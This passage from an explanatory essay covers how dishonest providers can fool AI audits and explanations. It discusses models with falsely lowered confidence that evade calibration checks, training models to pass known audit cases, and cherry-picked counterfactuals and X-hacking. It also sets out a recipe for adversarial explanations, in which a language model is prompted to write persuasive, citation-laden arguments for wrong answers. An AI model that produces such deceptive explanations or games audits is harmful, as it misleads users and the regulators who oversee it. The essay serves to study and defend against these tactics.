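The result applies only to the committed model, and a dishonest lender could use a different one for its customers. To rule this out, the lender would have to prove that each real score came from the committed model. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes such an audit, in which a financial institution proves that its credit scores come from the approved model. That proof would not stop Mirage on its own, because the approved model could be the one with artificially lowered confidence.

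### What the proofs cost

For the Credit model, the proof took 0.42 seconds and 2.79 MB of communication per case. All 9,000 test cases would take just over an hour and 25 GB, which is practical for a yearly audit. For the face model, Rabanser and colleagues estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 GB per photo. All 4,741 test photos would take about 18 days and 6 TB. They ran their benchmarks on a laptop, so better hardware should reduce the time. An auditor could also use fewer photos.

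Proofs are harder to produce for much larger models. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs as computationally prohibitive for language models with tens of billions of parameters. However, *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a framework designed to support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Even if a proof can be produced for a model that large, producing one for every case in an audit may still be impractical.

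Spot checks might reduce the number of evaluations an auditor has to run. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies audits in which an untrusted provider evaluates its model on a full sample and the auditor rechecks only part of it. To verify a rate to within a margin $g$, the provider needs on the order of $1/g^2$ evaluations and the auditor only $1/g$. For a margin of 0.02, that is 2,500 for the provider and 50 for the auditor, before constant factors. If a provider had falsified 2% of its results, 50 random checks would catch at least one false result about 64% of the time, and 150 checks about 95%.

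The method covers calibration in a chosen confidence band, though it needs more checks when few people fall into the band or group of interest. The auditor must still collect the full sample of real applicants. In principle, the face model's owner could commit to all its results and then prove only 150 that the auditor picks at random. This would take about 14 hours instead of 18 days. No one seems to have tried this combination.

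### Who is in the test data

Confidential Guardian can detect artificially lowered confidence only if the test data include the people affected. Mirage became much harder to detect as the team removed more of the targeted group from the test data. With the whole group removed, the model still looked slightly underconfident, probably because the training had also affected similar people just outside the group. A random sample of 1,000 Credit applicants would include only about 22 from the targeted group.

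Rabanser and colleagues prefer test data that the auditor has gathered, since a lender that supplied its own could leave out the group it discriminates against. The auditor also needs to know whether each person repaid. Applicants who gave up during a review never got a loan, so there is no repayment to check, and the auditor would have to use older loans or another lender's records.

A lender that sees the test data in advance could defeat the audit in another way. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this against similar audits of accuracy and fairness. In one version of the attack, the provider builds a training set from the auditor's own cases with their correct answers, then surrounds each case with near-copies that have the wrong answer. A decision tree trained on this data gets the audit cases right and most other people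 wrong. In one experiment, its accuracy was over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh data from the same population. Because the provider trains the tree honestly on the doctored data, even a proof of correct training would not expose the manipulation.

Luck and colleagues reviewed nine earlier schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. They didn't review Confidential Guardian or test calibration. But Confidential Guardian's published procedure treats the test data as public before the lender commits to a model. A lender could presumably train its model to report suitable confidence for the people in the test data and falsely low confidence for everyone else in the targeted group.

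The remedy is to reverse the order: the lender commits to its model first, and the auditor then draws fresh cases at random. Luck and colleagues prove that this works for accuracy. With 10,000 fresh cases, the auditor can set a pass mark so that it fails a good model, or passes one whose error rate is more than 4 percentage points over the limit, at most once in a thousand audits. The auditor usually needs new cases each time, because each audit reveals the cases it used.

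### When an honest model fails

An honest lender can fail the test too. The face model had an ECE of 0.067 before anyone attacked it, well above the suggested limit of 0.03. Honest errors can also fall mainly on one group. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) compared ways to train a filter for abusive comments. Unlike ordinary training, two methods intended to make the filter fairer produced toxicity scores above 0.99 for some harmless comments that mentioned a group, such as white people.

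Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat a failed audit as a reason to investigate, not as proof of intent. Overconfidence and underconfidence both produce a fail, so the result alone doesn't show which one occurred. An auditor could ask the lender to reveal the totals for the failed band, or repeat the proof for one group at a time. If the lender used Mirage, a group should have high accuracy but unusually low confidence.

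The auditor can require a correction without deciding whether the lender meant to discriminate, because applicants face the same delays either way. Temperature scaling, the usual correction, would not be enough, because it can't fix an error in one group's scores without also changing everyone else's.

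## Persuasive language-model explanations of wrong answers

Many AI tools now justify their answers in ordinary prose. Someone who wants a reviewer to accept a wrong answer can rewrite the explanation without changing the answer. Fan and colleagues call this an adversarial explanation attack. In their 2026 experiment, people who said they had relied on the explanation gave almost the same trust ratings whether the answer was wrong or right. Across all the ratings, though, people trusted wrong answers less than right ones. The experiment can't show how much harm the explanations did, because every answer came with one.

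### Writing an argument for a wrong answer

The attacker in this study makes four choices about an explanation:

- The reasoning can be a step-by-step derivation, an analogy, a list of deciding factors, a "what if" comparison, an admission of uncertainty, a change of perspective or a plain statement.
- The evidence can be citations and statistics, a formal proof or a general appeal to what the model has learned.
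- The tone can be neutral, flattering or sympathetic.
- The layout can be plain text or text with tables, bold type and emoji.

This gives 126 combinations. Fan and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available language model from 2024, to write the explanations. They prompted it to assume that the chosen answer was correct and to persuade the reader, usually in two to five sentences. A smaller model then rated how convincing each explanation was, and the team removed the weakest ones after checking them by hand.

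One survey question was about what keeps food out of the larynx during swallowing. The AI wrongly answered that the epiglottis moves up, when it folds down. The explanation included sympathy for the reader finding biology overwhelming, a comparison of the epiglottis to a lid that covers the airway, and a citation of a well-known physiology textbook with its ISBN. The lid comparison is fair and the textbook exists, so a reader who checked only those two things would find nothing wrong.

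### What 205 people trusted

The 205 participants came from a US university and Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each saw 40 multiple-choice exam questions with the AI's answer and an explanation. The AI was right on 10 and wrong on 30. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and chose a reason for the rating. For a question $q$ and a style of explanation $s$, Fan and colleagues measure the effect as

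$$\Delta T(q,s)=\mathbb{E}_u\big[T(u,q,e_A(q,s))\big]-\mathbb{E}_u\big[T(u,q,e_B(q))\big]$$

where $T$ is the rating from person $u$, $e_A$ is an explanation of a wrong answer and $e_B$ is an explanation of the right one. A positive value means that people trusted the wrong answer more.

| Ratings | Wrong answers | Right answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | about 4.4 | about 4.8 | −0.37 |
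| Relied on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 | −0.06 |
| Relied on prior knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 | −1.29 |
| Relied on trust in AI | 4.03 | 3.98 | +0.05 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 | −0.08 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |
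| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |

The paper's main finding is a comparison of two trust scores, 4.53 and 4.59, which covers about 65% of the ratings. The introduction also reports a positive gap, but the overall gap was negative by the paper's own formula. Participants weren't very trusting in either case, since the middle of the scale is 4.

People rated wrong answers higher than right ones in medicine and business, and also on hard questions, where wrong answers averaged 4.73 and right ones 4.53. On easy questions, wrong answers averaged 3.69 and right ones 4.98. Fan and colleagues suggest that people defer to an explanation when they can't easily check the answer themselves. This fits the results for difficulty, and it would put at risk a patient or junior doctor who asks an AI because the question is hard.

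People trusted explanations with citations and statistics more than those without in nearly every subject, though in mathematics they trusted formal proofs about as much. A neutral tone usually earned more trust than flattery or sympathy. The highest-ranked combination used step-by-step reasoning, citations, a neutral tone and visual formatting, and raised trust in wrong answers 0.91 points above trust in right ones. Fan and colleagues conclude that the attack works best when it looks like expert communication.

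The ranking of whole combinations is less reliable than the results for citations and tone. Five of the top ten combinations and all of the bottom ten use formal proofs, which appeared only in mathematics and logic. Participants gave 826 ratings to wrong answers in that subject, and 42 combinations include a proof, so these combinations averaged at most about 20 ratings each. With so few ratings, chance could easily put one combination near the top and another near the bottom.

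The results by age and initial trust are also mixed. Participants aged 18 to 24 rated wrong answers only 0.14 points below right ones, while every older group had a gap of at least 0.48. The paper lists people with high initial trust in AI among the most vulnerable, but those who strongly trusted it at the start had the largest gap of any trust group (4.61 for wrong answers and 5.78 for right ones). This group gave only 185 ratings, about as many as five participants would.

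### Why the ratings don't measure the harm

Sorting the ratings by the reason people gave could produce the main finding even if the explanations had no effect. Suppose 100 people rate a wrong answer, and 20 of them know it is wrong. Those 20 give low ratings and say they relied on what they knew. The other 80 can't tell, and most of them say they relied on the explanation. If the answer is right, the same 20 give high ratings and again say they relied on what they knew, while the other 80 still can't tell. The "explanation" group would then rate right and wrong answers similarly because its members couldn't tell which were right. The sorting was less clean in the real survey because people could also choose the explanation as their reason when they found it unconvincing.

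The same problem affects the paper's reported drop in average trust, from 4.1 after one detected attack to nearly 2.0 after ten in a row. The paper counts any rating of 1 to 3 as a detection, so the long streaks come from people who were already giving low ratings.

The paper defines its trust score as willingness to rely on the AI's answer, but in the survey, participants rated how much they trusted the explanation. Someone could trust the comparison of the epiglottis to a lid and still choose another answer. Participants also saw a warning if they left the page, and the team excluded nine people who left more than five times. This kept people's attention on the task but discouraged them from looking things up, which a careful reviewer would do.

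It is also unclear whether the explanations of right answers had any special framing. They had none in the formal definition, but in the description of the experiment they used the same template as the explanations of wrong answers. If the explanations of right answers were plainer, the reversal in medicine may partly reflect a preference for citations over plain statements.

To isolate the harm, researchers could randomly assign people to see the same wrong answer alone, with an ordinary explanation, or with a persuasive one. They would do the same with a right answer and record what people decided in each case. If 30% accepted the wrong answer on its own, 45% with an ordinary explanation and 50% with a persuasive one, the ordinary explanation would have added 15 percentage points and the attacker's wording another 5. The bail experiment with law students had a comparison group that saw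 the model's actual rules, but Fan and colleagues' study had no such group.

In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, participants see an AI's verdict, with or without an explanation, and either use it or choose to do more research. This choice is a more practical measure than a trust rating. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. When the answer was wrong and had no sources, people who saw an explanation got 17.2% of the questions right, fewer than those who saw the answer alone. Explanations also made people less likely to ask a follow-up question.

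### False headlines with and without an argument

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of a wrong verdict from the effect of the argument for it. It is the published version of the 2024 study mentioned earlier. In the experiment, 589 people each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw feedback from an AI and could change their rating. One randomly chosen group saw only a label, such as "This is false", and the other saw a label followed by a reason.

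GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's models, wrote the reasons by completing the sentences "This is true because…" and "This is false because…" for each headline. A reason counted as deceptive if it argued for the wrong verdict. The table shows the average final ratings, calculated from the paper's regression.

| Headline and AI's verdict | Label only | Label and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False headline, AI says false | 1.68 | 1.61 |
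| False headline, AI says true | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True headline, AI says true | 3.62 | 3.77 |
| True headline, AI says false | 2.61 | 2.36 |

The wrong label changed belief more than the explanation did. It raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and the explanation added 0.25. For true headlines, the label lowered belief by 1.01 points, and the explanation lowered it by another 0.25. Danry and colleagues report larger effects for the explanations, 0.32 and 0.72, but those are interaction terms, which also include the effects of honest explanations.

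Even this modest addition changed which headlines people found more believable. With wrong labels alone, people still rated the true headlines slightly higher than the false ones (2.61 against 2.39). With deceptive explanations, they rated the false headlines higher (2.64 against 2.36).

The explanations made little difference in a parallel test in which 610 people rated trivia statements. A wrong label alone raised belief in false statements from 2.29 to 3.48, and a wrong label with an explanation raised it to 3.47. Belief in true statements was 0.18 points lower with a deceptive explanation than with a wrong label alone, but the regression found no significant added effect. People may have known so little about the trivia that they accepted the label.

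Danry and colleagues also checked whether each explanation was logically valid, meaning that the verdict would have to be right if the explanation were true. Deceptive explanations about false headlines were less convincing when they were invalid, but validity made no significant difference for true headlines. The researchers recommend teaching people to spot faulty logic, which might help against careless explanations. But an attacker could discard invalid explanations before anyone saw them, and a valid argument can still rest on a false claim.

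People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a false headline's topic believed the headline more after a deceptive explanation. By contrast, Fan and colleagues found that people who relied on prior knowledge were better at distinguishing right from wrong answers, but the two studies measured different things. Someone can feel well informed about a topic without knowing whether a particular claim is true.

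Newer models can also argue people into false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory. Arguing against it produced more large changes in belief, but people were not inherently less susceptible to the misleading arguments for it. Because the study tested conversations, its results may not apply to a few sentences of explanation beside an answer.

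### Doctors who can judge the reasoning

Experts may find mistakes in an explanation that other people would miss. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or more scans. Some worked without AI, and the rest saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, a 2023 model. The table's last column gives the share of cases in which radiologists followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong.

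| Output from GPT-4 | Accuracy compared with no AI | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | +5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | +2.5 points | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only step-by-step reasoning produced a statistically significant gain in accuracy. It did not make radiologists more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis, and Spitzer and colleagues think the detailed reasoning helped radiologists find errors. The list of five did much worse, perhaps because it looked complete and discouraged radiologists from considering other options.

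The evidence on wrong diagnoses is limited because GPT-4 made only four errors in the step-by-step version. It was also right more often in that version (80%) than in the short one (75%), which gave the radiologists who saw the step-by-step version an advantage. Among cases where all three outputs were right or all three were wrong, the benefit of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant.

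Nobody designed these explanations to hide a mistake. Fan and colleagues' highest-ranked attack also used step-by-step reasoning, and their selection process removed explanations that sounded weak. A radiologist who can spot an ordinary error might miss one in an explanation that an attacker chose from many attempts.

Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its wrong advice. A 2025 trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, let doctors in Pakistan consult a language model about fictitious patients. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and about 70% consulted the model. Those who received advice with deliberate, clinically significant errors scored significantly lower than those who received error-free advice. Like Fan and colleagues'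 study, this comparison measures the harm from wrong advice as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of that harm came from the explanations.

Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on the reader and the format. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes a study by Xu and colleagues of skin diagnoses, in which explanations, including some from language models, made lay people defer more to the AI, while experienced doctors resisted wrong advice better. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), the most misleading format was text for people without AI experience (73.3%) and bar charts for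 people with it (59.0%).

### Checked citations

Fan and colleagues propose that software check every citation and number in an explanation against a database and mark each as verified or unverifiable. The software could also block explanations that fail. They didn't build or test this. It would catch invented references, which language models still produce, but it might miss a real source that doesn't support the answer.

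In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested real citations with 46 doctors who work in dermatology. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw an AI's answer with passages from medical guidelines and a textbook, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

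| Situation | At least one passage seemed supportive | No passage seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Doctor right, AI wrong: kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The doctors had good reason to take supportive passages seriously. The AI was right on 92.9% of questions where most of the doctors who rated the citations found at least one supportive, compared with 65.8% of the other questions. But when a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, doctors abandoned 15 of 23 correct answers. A passage can discuss the right disease and the right drug without answering the question, and a check that the passage exists would still mark it as verified.

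The study doesn't prove that the citations caused these changes. The doctors judged the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so those who found the answer convincing may have judged the passages more generously. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign good and bad citations at random or include a group without citations. The second row of the table also covers only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues cite an earlier study in which even randomly chosen citations increased people's stated trust.

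It would be better to check whether the source establishes the answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest showing the doctor whether it does and requiring an explicit check before the doctor changes an answer, but they haven't tested either idea. Any software used to judge the source would need to be independent of the model that wrote the explanation, because an attacker who controlled both could also supply the "verified" label.

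### Templates and instructions to the model

Fan and colleagues also propose restricting explanations to a fixed template, with step-by-step reasons and an explicit statement of uncertainty. They suggest stronger warnings on hard questions and in subjects where people are easily misled. They didn't test these proposals either. The radiology results give some support to step-by-step reasons, but a template can't guarantee that the reasons are true. Someone who can edit the model's instructions can also change the confidence it states.

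A template must also be protected from attackers, because an intruder who could edit it would control both the safeguard and the explanations. Locking the template and logging every change would help against intruders, but a dishonest provider could still write a misleading template.

When Costello and colleagues instructed the model to give only accurate information, its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell sharply. One newer model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote them. Corrections after the conversation reversed the effect on belief. A provider could easily add the accuracy instruction, and it should reduce harm from users or contractors who can't remove it. An attacker with access to the full prompt could delete it or switch to a more compliant model.

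### Asking the reader to think first

Some remedies try to change how people use an explanation. Danry and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment on food choices in which people had only limited access to the AI's recommendations and had to think for themselves. They overrelied on the AI less often but found the process more demanding. In another experiment, an AI that asked questions about an argument helped people recognise faulty logic better than one that gave correct explanations. Neither experiment included an attacker, and Danry and colleagues warn that a deceptive system could ask misleading questions.

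Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's is not enough to keep people from being misled. Participants in both the headline and dermatology studies answered first, and many still changed a correct judgement to match the AI's wrong one. They might have done better if they could also have looked for evidence elsewhere, which Chanda and colleagues told the doctors not to do.

A reviewer who does look elsewhere should check the answer as well as the reasons given for it, because a language model's stated reasons can omit what drove its answer even when no attacker is involved. Spitzer and colleagues say this problem makes explanations of little help in verifying the model's reasoning. For the swallowing question, a reviewer could check in the cited textbook which way the epiglottis moves. For a loan or a diagnosis, the equivalent check might be a second assessment by someone who hasn't seen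 the AI's explanation. None of these experiments tested such checks against explanations written to deceive.

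## The explanation a bank must give a rejected applicant

A doctor who doubts an AI's answer can look for evidence elsewhere. A rejected loan applicant usually has only the bank's letter. She can't query the model or see how it treated other people, and the explanation comes from the company she would have to challenge if the refusal was discriminatory. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that such an explanation can't do what the law wants from it. Their argument has four premises:

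1. The bank and the applicant have opposed interests.
2. Many explanations fit the same decision, and none is uniquely correct.
3. The bank chooses which one the applicant sees.
4. The law wants explanations so that people can trust a decision, contest it or do better next time, and only a true explanation serves those purposes.

The argument covers post hoc explanations of single decisions, such as those from LIME and SHAP. Bordt and colleagues accept that these are useful in cooperative settings, where everyone wants to find the flaws, such as when a company develops a skin-cancer tool with the doctors who will use it.

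### Where the bank's interests differ from the applicant's

The interests of the bank and the applicant partly overlap. A bank earns money from loans that people repay, so it has some reason to tell an applicant it narrowly rejected what would change the decision, but no reason to tell her that her sex counted against her. Their interests therefore conflict most when she wants to contest the refusal, and less when she wants to know how to succeed next time (what lawyers and researchers call recourse).

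Bordt and colleagues also point out that people learn to trust an expert over many exchanges, and would eventually stop trusting one who gave a false explanation. An applicant may deal with a bank only once. But the bank sends thousands of letters, and a regulator could compare them, so an outright lie carries some risk, though a true statement that leaves out the important part carries much less.

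### One refusal, two true explanations

A counterfactual explanation tells the applicant what would have changed the decision, for example "with €10,000 more income you would have received the loan." To find one, a program looks for the most similar application that gets a different answer:

$$x'=\underset{z}{\arg\min}\;d(x,z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(z)\neq f(x)$$

Here $x$ is the real application, $f$ is the model's decision and $d$ measures how much two applications differ. Many programs stop at an application that is close enough, because finding the closest can take too long.

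Suppose a bank's model gives one point for every €1,000 of annual income, five points for every year in the current job and 12 points for being a man. The bank lends to anyone with at least 60 points. A woman who earns €30,000 and has been in her job for four years gets 30 + 20 = 50 points, so the bank refuses her.

| What could have been different | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| She earns €10,000 more | 60 | Loan |
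| She is a man | 62 | Loan |

Both statements are true, and the bank sends her the one about income. If she gets a raise of €10,000 and applies again, she will get the loan, which will seem to confirm that the bank was honest. She won't find out that a man with her original income and job would have got the loan the first time, or that women always need €12,000 more income than men with the same time in the job.

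This model is so simple that the bank could explain it completely by publishing the points. Bordt and colleagues are concerned with models that nobody can summarise this way. On German Credit, which has 20 inputs, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. A bank would therefore have many to choose from, though the count doesn't show how many involve substantially different reasons or how many an applicant could act on.

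Feature attributions leave the bank a similar choice. Bordt and colleagues used four methods to explain one model's prediction for one person in the Adult Income data. One version of SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to age, while DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, ranked capital gains highest. They cite a review of 25 explanation methods, most of which have their own settings.

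SHAP charts also depend on the model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest gave the same answer for 94% of patients, but their SHAP charts could look quite different even when they agreed about a patient. In another test, a breast-cancer classifier was right 96% of the time. Its SHAP charts were hard to tell from those of a classifier trained on random labels, which was right only 36% of the time.

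Most of these comparisons cover only a handful of people, so they show that explanations can differ but not how often the difference would matter to an applicant. Explanations that differ can still be true. The two counterfactuals in the loan example don't contradict each other, and an applicant who received both would understand the decision better than one who received only one. The harm comes from letting the bank choose which explanation to give.

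### Detecting a cherry-picked counterfactual

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, published in January 2026, defines this kind of picking and tests whether an auditor could detect it. The definition starts with every counterfactual that the bank's models $\mathcal{F}$ and explanation methods $\mathcal{A}$ could produce for an applicant $x$:

$$\mathcal{E}(x)=\{A_f(x)\;:\;f\in\mathcal{F},\,A\in\mathcal{A}\}$$

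The bank also has a rule for ranking counterfactuals, such as "prefer the one that changes the fewest details." The bank cherry-picks if it shows a counterfactual when another one ranks higher.

In the loan example, both counterfactuals change one detail, so the bank can show either under this rule. Telling the woman that she needed €5,000 more and another year in her job would have broken the rule, because that explanation changes two details.

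A bank can also look at the counterfactuals before it states its rule. The paper's example is a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The table shows two of the counterfactuals available to the bank.

| What would have to change | Details changed | Distance from her application |
|---|---|---|
| €3,000 more income, and being a man | 2 | 1.044 |
| €1,000 more income, a permanent job, and being a year older | 3 | 1.025 |

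A lender would choose the first counterfactual if its rule is to change as few details as possible, and the second if its rule is to minimise distance, measured after putting all the details on a common scale. Both rules are standard, so a lender that wants to avoid mentioning gender can announce the distance rule and show the second counterfactual. The paper calls this "omittance".

The paper then simulates a dishonest lender using the Adult Income data. The lender runs DiCE ten times for each person, changing the seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) each time. The lender avoids any counterfactual that changes sex, marital status or family relationship. The auditor gets the lender's code, seeds and stated rule.

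If the lender claimed to minimise distance, checking ten people was enough to expose it, because some of its explanations were not the closest available. If it claimed to change the fewest details, checking the same ten people found no violations, but checking 100 found eight. A random sample of ten from those 100 would miss all eight about 42% of the time, so the size of the audit matters a lot.

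Cherry-picking is harder to detect for an auditor without the seeds. The paper compared 100 pairs of runs, each averaged over 500 people. In each pair, one run could change any detail, while the other could change only those that were not sensitive. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer details on average. This can happen because DiCE stops at the first counterfactual that works, and a narrower search can reach a simpler one first. Changing the seeds often affected the usual quality measures more than cherry-picking did, and an auditor who looked only at those measures could not tell cherry-picking from a change of seeds.

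An auditor with 500 explanations could also count how often each detail appears and notice that sex never does. The lender could reasonably reply that applicants can't act on advice to change their sex. A filter that excludes sex makes counterfactuals more useful for recourse but also hides discrimination, so the auditor can't infer the lender's motive from it.

Applicants who have only their letters are in the weakest position. The paper proves that they can't detect cherry-picking if the lender might have used any model and any method. They might detect it if the lender has claimed to use a simple model. In a linear scorecard, for example, more income either always helps or always hurts. If one applicant's letter gives too little income as the reason for refusal and another's gives too much, the lender can't have used the scorecard it described. Applicants would have to compare their letters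 to notice this.

Cherry-picking is also much easier to prove than to rule out. A single better counterfactual proves it, but an honest lender would have to show that no better one exists among a possibly enormous number of counterfactuals.

### Searching for a model with a convenient SHAP report

A bank can also get the explanation it wants by choosing a different model. *X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) names this practice after p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and publish only the ones with significant results. An X-hacker trains many models and keeps an accurate one with a convenient explanation, usually from SHAP. Unlike a company that fairwashes with a false summary, the X-hacker shows the real explanation of a real model but doesn't mention the other models.

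Sharma and colleagues tried this on 23 public datasets. For each, they trained an ordinary random forest and noted which input SHAP ranked first. They then ran auto-sklearn, a program that builds and tests models automatically, for an hour to search for a model that was more accurate than the forest but had that input outside its top three.

The search found no such model for about a third of the datasets. For a similar share, almost every more accurate model met the condition. An honest analyst who kept the most accurate model for one of these datasets would probably also have changed the explanation, so the change alone would not be evidence of cheating. In heart disease data, several of the more accurate models reversed the apparent effect of a patient's height.

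A search designed to find accuracy and a convenient explanation together took about six minutes on average to produce a suitable model on datasets where one existed. Training models first and sorting through them afterwards took roughly ten times as long.

X-hacking is less clearly harmful in lending than in science. A researcher can report a model and never use it, but a bank that explains its chosen model to an applicant should also be using that model to decide. If the search finds a model that relies less on sex, women may benefit. However, the new model might make much the same decisions, with SHAP attributing them to other inputs that carry the same information. Sharma and colleagues found that how vulnerable a dataset is to X-hacking depends on how much its inputs overlap, which makes this outcome plausible. But they targeted whichever input ranked first, whether or not it was sensitive,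 so their results don't show how often a lender could hide the influence of sex or race.

### Fixing the method in advance

The January 2026 paper recommends that lenders disclose every setting and random seed, and that each industry agree on common rules for producing explanations. If a regulator fixed the method, the ranking rule and the seeds before a bank explained any decisions, the bank could no longer choose which counterfactual to give the applicant. This is probably the best objection to the premise that the bank has that choice.

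A regulator can take the choice of explanation method away from the bank by requiring a reasonable method, chosen by someone with nothing to gain from the result in a particular case. Bordt and colleagues would object that there is no principled reason to prefer one method over another, but the required method doesn't have to be uniquely correct.

The bank would still choose the model and how to encode the data, so X-hacking would remain possible. Bordt and colleagues concluded that anyone unwilling to give a lender this much discretion should require a model that people can read directly. They expected such models to be harder to manipulate but knew of no research testing this against a dishonest provider.

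If a fixed method allows only changes that an applicant can make, it will never reveal that sex mattered, but if it allows any change, some applicants will get advice they can't use. To serve both purposes, a regulator could require two statements, one about what the applicant can change and one about whether the decision would have been different for someone of another sex. The woman in the loan example would then learn that €10,000 more would have been enough and that a man would not have needed it.

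### What a counterfactual is worth to the applicant

Someone who mainly wants a loan may not need the complete reason for the refusal. Bordt and colleagues are right that a false explanation won't help an applicant do better next time, but a cherry-picked counterfactual can be true. The advice about income would get the woman her loan, even though the bank chose it to protect itself.

Even true advice can go out of date. For a typical person in the German Credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues generated counterfactuals that would reverse the decision of one model, a set of boosted trees. Fewer than half also reversed the decision of a logistic regression trained for the same task, though the two models were about equally accurate (76% and 74%). An applicant who spends two years following the bank's advice could find that the bank has changed its model. The bank could solve this by promising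 to lend to anyone who makes the stated change within a set time, provided nothing else gets worse. That promise would also give the bank a reason to state the change accurately.

The argument of Bordt and colleagues is therefore weakest when applied to recourse. It is much stronger for an applicant who suspects discrimination, because a true statement that she would have been approved with a higher income gives her nothing to contest.

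### Whether testing the explanation helps

Bordt and colleagues consider whether an outside examiner could make the bank's explanations reliable by testing them. The examiner would have to query the model to find out whether an explanation has anything to do with it. But an examiner who can query the model can measure discrimination in its decisions directly, without needing the explanation. An examiner who also gets the source code and training data can confirm that the bank ran its explanation software properly, but not that it chose the right explanation, because no single right one exists.

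The examiner can query the model and so doesn't need the explanation, but the applicant can't. She would have more reason to believe her letter if a regulator regularly checked a random sample of letters. Counterfactuals are easy to check, because the examiner can submit the application with the suggested change and see whether the decision changes. This would catch false advice, but not a bank that gave true advice about income without disclosing that the applicant's sex also affected the decision.

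Bordt and colleagues also acknowledge more research is needed on what an examiner can establish from queries alone. An examiner might still use an explanation to decide where to look, for instance if it includes an input that nobody had thought of as a stand-in for race.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. In 2022, Bordt and colleagues wrote that the GDPR contained no general right to an explanation and that the EU's highest court would have to settle what the regulation did require. That court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, settled much of this for automated decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

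The case began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment company, had automatically rated her not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet gave her information that showed very good credit standing, and told her only that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her.

The Court ruled that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be short and clear enough for her to understand which of her data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court added that telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

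This makes cherry-picking riskier for a European bank. The bank in the loan example used the woman's sex, so a letter that mentioned only her income would probably not tell her which of her data the bank had used. A bank that used a stand-in for sex could comply more easily by naming the stand-in.

The Austrian court that referred the case had also asked whether the explanation must contain enough for the applicant to check its accuracy, because it feared that companies could otherwise give false information. An expert it appointed had recommended disclosing the formula, the value assigned to each of the customer's details, and scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not require these disclosures. It held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain why the actual rating differed from the one it had reported. If a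 company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the part that a high-risk AI system played in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the main elements of that decision. The Act treats most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Unlike the GDPR right, this one also covers decisions that a person helped make, but it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Article 86 was due to apply from August 2026, but the 2026 amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, so it is doubtful whether someone refused a loan in December 2026 can rely on Article 86 yet.

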